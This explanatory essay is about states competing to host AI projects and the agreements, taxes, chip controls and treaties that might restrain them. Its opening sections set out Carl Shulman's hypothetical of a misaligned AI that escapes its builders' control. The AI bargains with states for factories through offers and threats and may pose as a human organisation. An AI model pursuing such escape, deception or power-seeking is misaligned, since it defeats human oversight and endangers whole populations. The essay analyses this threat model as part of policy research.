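In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described how an AI system might bargain with states on its own behalf. No such deal between an AI system and a state is known. His scenario assumes that the system is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those of its builders. It also assumes that the system has already escaped their control and negotiates better than any human.

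Such a system might approach states that are behind in AI. Shulman mentions North Korea, and also China and Russia if the United States and its allies were in the lead. The system would ask for workers and for server farms or robot factories that it controlled. In return it would offer technology to help the state catch up, perhaps including the robot industry that could multiply a small country's income, and it could add threats to the offer. Shulman thinks it could offer a lot because it would embody technology "maybe worth as much as the planet".

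A state that refused would have to worry that the leading powers would keep pulling ahead, and that some other government or organisation would take the deal. This rivalry could have the same effect as the special payment in the three-state example. Suppose that being the only one of the three with the new technology is worth another 8. A state that accepts alone then gets 3 + 8 − 10, or 1, instead of −7. Since refusing gets it 0 at best, it accepts regardless of what it expects the others to do. The others reason in the same way, so no state gets the lead and each ends up at −7, without the system having paid anyone the extra 8.

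### The allies of Cortés

Shulman compares the system's position with that of the Spaniards who conquered Mexico, an analogy he takes from the writing of an OpenAI employee. The Spaniards' small force had better weapons and could win local battles, but it could not defeat an empire alone. Peoples who resented Aztec rule joined the Spaniards and supplied most of the army that overthrew the Aztecs. The Spaniards then gradually subjugated these allies too.

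The Spanish conquest of Mexico supports much of this. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. His most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and largely cut off from trade. The Tlaxcalans fought him before they joined him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital and killed hundreds of them. According to Spanish chronicles, Aztec envoys then asked Tlaxcala to help kill the survivors, and a young Tlaxcalan commander was in favour. The other leaders rejected joint resistance because they trusted the Aztecs, their old enemies, even less than the Spaniards. The next year, tens of thousands of local soldiers helped Cortés take the capital.

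The comparison is weaker in other ways. Smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war, including the new Aztec emperor, so alliances explain only part of the conquest. The Tlaxcalans also couldn't know how many more Spaniards would follow, whereas governments today know how the conquest ended, and many AI researchers have publicly warned them about losing control of AI. Finally, one famous success can't show how often such a strategy works. Few people cite the Spanish expedition that Maya fighters drove off in 1517 as a precedent.

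The allies' later history is more mixed than Shulman suggests. Tlaxcala lost its independence, and epidemics killed most of its people, but it kept its own council and some special rights for almost 300 years. Huejotzingo, another ally, complained to the Spanish king in 1560 that he taxed it heavily despite its help. Some allies did better than the peoples who resisted, at least for a while. This makes the analogy more troubling, because joining the newcomers may have been a sensible choice for Tlaxcala even though the region lost badly.

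### Whether a state would take the deal

Patel doubted that any government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China and Russia would refuse such a bargain. Shulman answered, "One might hope that." He thought the AI could start by offering things whose benefits the state could check immediately. He added that the AI might have to give up little to treat its partners well later, so its promise to do so might even be true.

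Trading in small steps would avoid part of the trust problem, because a state can test a medicine or a machine before it provides the next building. But the state can't test what the system will do once it no longer needs the state's help. Developers in special economic zones face the same commitment problem, except that here the host is the one relying on a promise.

Distrust also protects states less than one might expect. Suppose a state in the original three-state example thinks it has only a 20 percent chance of receiving the promised 3, which makes the promise worth 0.6. If it expects both others to refuse, accepting is clearly a bad idea. If it expects one of them to accept, it loses 10 by refusing and 9.4 by accepting, so it accepts even though it doubts it will be paid. By contrast, the special offer of 11 works only on a state that is more than 91 percent sure of being paid. Distrust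 is therefore best at stopping the first state from accepting. It can also stop the others if accepting puts a state in more danger than its neighbours, as hosting many machines it doesn't control probably would. In this example, an extra expected loss of 0.6 would cancel the value of the promise.

Other countries might attack a state that took the deal, or cut off its trade. Shulman replies that the system could strengthen its allies so quickly that attacking them would soon be too dangerous, and that it would need fewer allies if it made each one stronger. This depends on the ally surviving while it builds the sites and obtains the chips. North Korea has nuclear weapons, which would protect it better than most states, but it has very little electricity to offer. A small state without such weapons would be an easy target until the promised help arrived.

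Leaders might also see the danger. Shulman thinks public warnings by prominent AI scientists have made this more likely, though he worries that officials who care only about beating a rival would listen to the scientists who play down the risk. The system could argue that it never agreed to obey the people who built it and has no wish to harm anyone. Patel pointed out that it might also pose as a human organisation, so the government wouldn't know whom it was dealing with. Patel supported Shulman's view that skilled persuasion can work with the example of Lyndon Johnson, who convinced segregationist politicians for decades that he was on their side, and then as president did the opposite of what they expected.

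The system would also only need to persuade a country's leaders, whose interests may differ from the country's. For example, a ruler who expects to be overthrown has little to lose from a deal that puts everyone else at risk.

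## Agreements and penalties that could limit the competition

Governments that compete for AI projects could agree to stop undercutting each other on taxes or safety rules. But each would be tempted to stay out of the agreement while the others kept to it. Such a holdout state would benefit from the others' restraint and face fewer rivals for the projects they turned down.

### Why agreements tend to stay small

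Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries would join an agreement that no outside authority can enforce. He had pollution and similar problems in mind, but the model also works for restraint in AI. All countries are identical, and each chooses how much restraint, q, to practise. Its payoff is

payoff = w × Q − c × q² / 2

where Q is the total restraint of all countries, w is what each country gains from a unit of restraint anywhere, and c measures how fast the cost of its own restraint rises.

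A country that acts alone counts only its own gain and chooses *w/c*. If *m* countries sign an agreement, each member counts the gain to all members and chooses *mw/c*. Non-members still choose *w/c*. The table gives a ten-country example from a paper for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each non-member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
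| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten countries join, each gets 20,000. But a country that leaves gets 32,600, because it still benefits from the restraint of the other nine and practises very little itself. Countries have a reason to leave until only three members remain. A country that left then would get 4,600, the same as by staying. With *m* members,

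gain from leaving = (w² / 2c) × (m − 1) × (m − 3)

A member's gain from leaving is zero when the agreement has three members and 12,600 when it has ten, so the incentive to leave grows as more countries join. The formula doesn't include the total number of countries, so an agreement among 190 identical countries would also shrink to three members.

Members are tempted to leave because the punishment is mild. When one of ten members leaves, the others only reduce their restraint from 400 units each to 360. They could threaten to give up all restraint, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too. Barrett also modelled countries that face the same choice repeatedly, and allowed only punishments that the other countries would have no reason to call off. He again found that an agreement achieves little when many countries share the problem.

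The number three depends on the model's formulas for costs and benefits. Under other formulas, a stable agreement can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them, though with many countries a large agreement tends to form only when it would achieve little. The model also leaves out payments and trade penalties.

Less ambitious agreements can keep more members (Harstad 2024, *On International Cooperation*). In the ten-country example, if the agreement requires only 35 percent of the restraint that would be best for its members, each country gets 11,550 by staying and 11,540 by leaving, so all ten stay. Together they get 115,500, twice as much as with a strict agreement among three. A less ambitious agreement suits taxes and subsidies, where every bit of restraint helps, but it may not help much against a disaster that a single reckless project could cause.

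Harstad adds that members can choose to offer only a short-term agreement until enough countries join. In his climate model, short-term agreements discourage investment in clean technology, which also hurts countries that haven't joined and gives them a reason to do so.

### The last holdout

A state that stays out of an agreement on hosting can take the business the members refuse. Suppose a developer would pay up to $10 billion for a site with loose rules, and five small states with equally good sites would each accept $1 billion. Competition keeps the price near $1 billion. If four of the states sign an agreement to refuse the developer, the fifth can ask for almost $10 billion, so it has far more to lose by signing.

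Elsayyad and Konrad (2012), in *Fighting multiple tax havens*, found that when the OECD's campaign closes some tax havens, the others become more profitable and more reluctant to quit. Persuading havens one by one therefore costs more than a single agreement with all of them, and may fail. *Tax havens compliance with international standards* (2016) also finds that simultaneous compliance works best. Under some conditions, a haven that complies alone doesn't reduce other countries' losses.

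States could write a treaty that takes effect only once every possible host has signed it. But the last state left to sign could then block the treaty and demand a lot in return for signing.

Penalties can make staying out of an agreement less attractive. In the ten-country example, all ten would stay if each member imposed trade restrictions that cost a non-member 1,400. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Members later added a fund to help poorer countries switch, and every country eventually joined. But industry had found affordable substitutes, so restraint cost much less than it probably would in AI.

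Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A small state may doubt that its main trading partners would stop trading with it over one data centre.

### How the global minimum tax deals with holdouts

In 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a plan that includes a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. No country has to adopt the tax, but those that signed up agreed to let others apply it.

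Suppose a small state taxes a subsidiary's $1 billion software profit at 5 percent. Governments can still collect the 10 points missing from the 15 percent global minimum, and Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Package* sets out the order in which they can do so. The small state can collect the money first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can share it under the undertaxed profits rule.

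| Situation | Small state collects | Other states collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | $50m | $0 | $50m |
| Minimum tax, no domestic top-up | $50m | $100m | $150m |
| Minimum tax and domestic top-up | $150m | $0 | $150m |

The company pays $150 million whether or not the small state joins, so the state's low rate no longer attracts the company. If the state stays out, $100 million of that tax goes to other governments. Ireland and the UAE have introduced domestic top-up taxes. This design solves much of the problem in Barrett's model, because a state that stays out loses revenue instead of gaining it. Enough home countries and large markets must take part for it to work, but not every haven has to join.

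Governments can also observe the relevant facts fairly well. Companies report their profits and taxes for each country, tax authorities exchange these reports, and participating governments review each other's laws.

*A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) models small tax havens that compete with a larger country and finds that a 15 percent minimum tax lowers the havens' revenue and welfare, though the larger country gains more than they lose. The minimum doesn't apply to small companies, so the havens can still offer them lower rates.

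### Why data centres can still pay less than 15 percent

The minimum tax exempts part of the profit of companies with real operations in a country. In 2026 the exempt amount is 7.4 percent of the book value of buildings and equipment there, plus 9.4 percent of payroll. Both rates fall to 5 percent in 2033.

A data centre has so much equipment that this exemption can cover most of its profit. Suppose a site has equipment and buildings worth $10 billion, a payroll of $10 million and a profit of $1 billion. About $741 million of the profit is exempt. If the host taxes the whole profit at 5 percent, the top-up of 10 percentage points applies only to the remaining $259 million and comes to about $26 million. The company pays about $76 million in all, compared with $150 million for the software subsidiary. Its tax rises as the equipment loses value and as the exemption rates fall.

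Governments can also replace low tax rates with cash. Suppose a company has a profit of $1,000 million, owes $200 million in tax and receives a credit of $100 million. Under the rules, a credit that only reduces the tax bill counts as a tax cut, so the company's rate falls to 10 percent and it owes a top-up. If the government must pay out any unused credit in cash within four years, the credit counts as income instead. The rate is then 200 / 1,100, or about 18 percent, and no top-up is due, although the government still gives up $100 million.

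The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) describes a further allowance, which participating governments approved in January 2026. Companies can count certain ordinary tax credits as tax paid, up to 5.5 percent of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of equipment and buildings, whichever is greater. If the $10 billion site depreciates by $1.6 billion a year, the limit is $88 million. A factory with the same payroll but less equipment would have a lower limit.

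To qualify, an incentive must be generally available and depend on what the company spends or physically produces. A credit for a share of spending on servers could therefore qualify, but a deal negotiated with one developer would not. An ordinary tax holiday doesn't qualify either, because it exempts whatever profit a site makes.

The minimum tax applies to profits, so its calculations leave out sales tax exemptions, cheap electricity and free land. Governments can therefore keep using these kinds of incentives to compete for data centres, as American states already do. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* predicts that the 2026 changes will influence how countries design incentives. The shift probably favours rich hosts, because a poor state can promise to tax future profits lightly but may not have the cash for subsidies now.

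### The exemption for American companies

On its first day in office in January 2025, the Trump administration withdrew American support for the global minimum tax agreement. It objected most to the rule that lets other countries tax an American company's profits, even those from the United States. In May 2025, Congress proposed an extra tax on certain payments to people and companies from countries with such rules, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*. The next month, the G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American companies, and the wider group of countries approved the details in January 2026.

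Since then, companies with an American parent have been able to avoid other countries' top-up taxes under both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Only the host's domestic top-up still applies. If the software subsidiary in the example belonged to an American company and the small state had no domestic top-up, the company would pay $50 million plus any U.S. tax it owed.

The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets companies average their taxes across countries. A company that pays 25 percent on $1 billion in one country and nothing on $1 billion in another has an average rate of 12.5 percent, so it may owe little additional US tax. The FACT Coalition, an advocacy group, argues that this gives American companies more room to use tax havens than the global rules would.

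The exemption matters especially for AI because five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Mondaq's *Frequently Asked Questions For Hong Kong SAR And The Chinese Mainland* says the exemption is likely to matter most to American groups in low-tax places without a domestic top-up tax. A small state that wants to attract American developers now has a reason to drop its own top-up tax or never introduce one. But it would then lose revenue from non-American multinationals, because their home countries could still collect the top-up tax.

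A state can't easily tax other multinationals while exempting American ones. Under the January agreement, other countries can recognise a domestic top-up tax only if it applies to all large multinationals in the same way. In September 2026 the governments also agreed that "explicitly conditional taxes" don't count towards the minimum, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*.

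The agreement now depends much more on hosts choosing to tax American companies, and the governments have promised to review its effects by 2029. In its *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement*, the Government of Ireland welcomed the review and the certainty the package brings. Price (2026) points out in *The Pillar Two "Side-by-Side" Safe Harbour* that Britain may lose revenue because it can no longer top up the tax on low-taxed profits that American groups hold through British companies.

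The exemption also supports the objection that international rules protect the leading countries. Small states lost some of their ability to undercut others, while the country with the largest AI companies threatened new taxes to get better terms for those companies.

### Conditions on access to large markets

A large market can set conditions for products from any country, much as ports set conditions for foreign ships. EU rules can spread when companies change the products they sell outside the EU to match, or when other governments copy the law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that both were likely for parts of the EU's AI regulation.

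Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that sell the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which describes how to comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

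This is some evidence that companies will change their behaviour to sell in Europe. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so a safety test for Europe can also protect users elsewhere. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before these rules applied, so it is hard to tell how much the Act changed. The evidence that other governments copy the EU is also mixed. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, like the EU's, puts extra duties on high-impact uses, while the United States has moved away from such rules.

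Access to Europe also has a limited value. A developer that makes $2 billion a year there has good reason to comply if loose rules elsewhere would save it $500 million, but it may prefer to leave if skipping the tests would bring it a breakthrough worth $10 billion.

This tool needs a few large markets to take part, but not the host's consent. Regulators can test a model on sale and demand documents from its developer. They have much less power over a model that never reaches their market, and the Act doesn't generally cover research and testing before a model goes on sale. A developer could therefore train a dangerous system in a small state and use it only for internal research.

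Small states outside the EU have no vote on its rules, but their companies must follow them to sell there. This makes a host with loose rules less attractive to developers. The rules may favour large developers, which can spread the cost of testing over more customers. But most of those developers are American, so the EU can hardly be using the rules to protect a lead of its own.

### Conditions on the supply of chips

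Conditions on access to chips can apply before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to keep developers from training frontier AI in states where it is more likely to be unsafe or insecure. A new international agency would set safeguards and monitor AI, and the chip agreement would encourage states to take part. The paper treats the American export controls of October 2022 as the beginning of such a system.

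An agreement among suppliers would need only a few governments, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Barrett's result is less discouraging here, because three to five suppliers can achieve far more by agreeing than three to five possible hosts can. But a supplier that refuses sales loses money, and one that stays out of the agreement can charge more. China would have this advantage if it could make enough advanced chips to export.

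Suppliers can observe sales and often detect large sites from their electricity use, but they can't tell from outside whether a site is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A useful agreement would therefore need either inspections or monitoring equipment built into the chips.

Under a treaty, a host state would have to give foreign inspectors access to its most valuable sites. In return, the treaty could guarantee chips to every state that passes inspection, even during a trade dispute. Today's American export licences don't provide that guarantee.

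The objection that the leaders are protecting themselves is strongest against conditions on supply, because a supplier with its own AI industry can use them to delay foreign rivals while claiming to act for safety. The conditions would be easier to defend if American developers had to accept the same inspections at home.

### Paying states to abstain

Governments could also reward states that refuse to host dangerous projects. The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to cooperate on it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

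About 190 states have joined the NPT, and far fewer have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. But the bargain has failed in several ways:

- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.
- Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member and inspectors visited its declared sites.
- North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
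- In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, although it was still outside the treaty. A holdout therefore received a benefit meant to reward members.

Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it. States leading in AI could meet similar resentment if they asked others to stop building powerful AI while continuing to build it themselves.

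Sharing the benefits of AI could be safer than sharing those of nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A state that uses an AI model over the internet gets no chips and learns little about how to train a frontier model, so it could receive medical or teaching services without gaining the means to host powerful AI. But the provider could cut off these services at any time, while a reactor already in the country would be harder to shut off.

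Verification would probably be harder. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares data centres to nuclear facilities, since both have permitted and forbidden uses. It also argues that nuclear-weapon-free zones and the non-proliferation agreements with North Korea and Iran relied mainly on IAEA safeguards, not on separate inspection systems. One agency might likewise check several AI agreements. But inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what is there, and no similar check would reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original stays in place.

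The payments also have to be large enough to persuade small states not to host dangerous projects. Paying countries by population may be fair, but it would give small states too little. If a fund divided $100 billion equally among the world's 8 billion people, a country of one million would receive $12.5 million. In the earlier example, hosting a dangerous project was worth $5 billion to a country, whatever its size.

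Paying 40 possible hosts $5 billion each would cost $200 billion, as much as the expected harm from that one project. If chip controls left only three states able to host it, the cost would fall to $15 billion. Payments and chip controls therefore work better together. The paying governments would also need to make each year's payment depend on a new inspection, because a state paid in full in advance would have little reason to keep refusing to host the project.

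A state that accepts payment to stay out of the competition gives up the chance to build an industry and train its own engineers. If AI later multiplied the income of other hosts, a fixed payment would be very small by comparison. The state could instead ask for a share of AI profits, which would grow with the industry. Without such a share, the leading states would keep the technology, and the states they paid would remain customers.

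### What treaty proposals would do about non-members

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until developers could do so safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction.

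The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat fewer than several widely used models have needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be monitored. Sixteen of these chips would take about two years to reach the ban's limit, even running efficiently the whole time. The agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because better methods would allow developers to train more capable AI within the same computing limit.

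Scher and colleagues want every country to join because a pause among only the leading countries wouldn't last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without stopping anyone else, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The coalition would offer hesitant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions and visa bans. If a state tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project. A small host would therefore risk much more than smaller gains from trade. But these threats would work only if the United States and China both carried them out, and either might be tempted to protect a friendly holdout it found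 useful.

The coalition would track new chips from the factory and use inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find existing ones. The largest sites would be fairly easy to find. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw only about 20 kilowatts, so a group of chips just above the limit would be much harder to detect.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to chips.

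The Scher proposal would restrain the leaders more than the NPT restrained the nuclear powers, because the United States and China would have to stop too. Its designers accept that the United States would lose its technological lead. But the two countries would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, and other states would join later, if at all. Everyone could keep using today's AI, most of which belongs to companies in those two countries. It would therefore matter a lot to a small state whether the treaty guaranteed access to that AI or let the council decide.
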